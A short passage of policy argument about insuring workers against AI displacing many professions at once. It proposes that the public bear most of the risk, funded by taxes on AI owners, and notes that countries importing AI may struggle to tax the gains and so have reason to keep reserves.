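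Ordinary insurance works because houses don't all burn down in the same year, whereas AI might overtake a dozen professions at once and leave the government owing money to all their trainees. But AI good enough to do that would probably also make the economy much richer, so there would be more money to pay them. This is a good reason for the public to bear most of the risk, and for the owners of AI companies to cover a large share of the cost through taxes.

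It works only if the government can tax those gains. A country that buys its AI from abroad could lose the income tax its surgeons used to pay, while the profits go to companies it can't easily tax. Such a country also has the most reason to keep a reserve. Collecting the money in advance would be safer, for instance by setting aside part of what its hospitals save by using AI.
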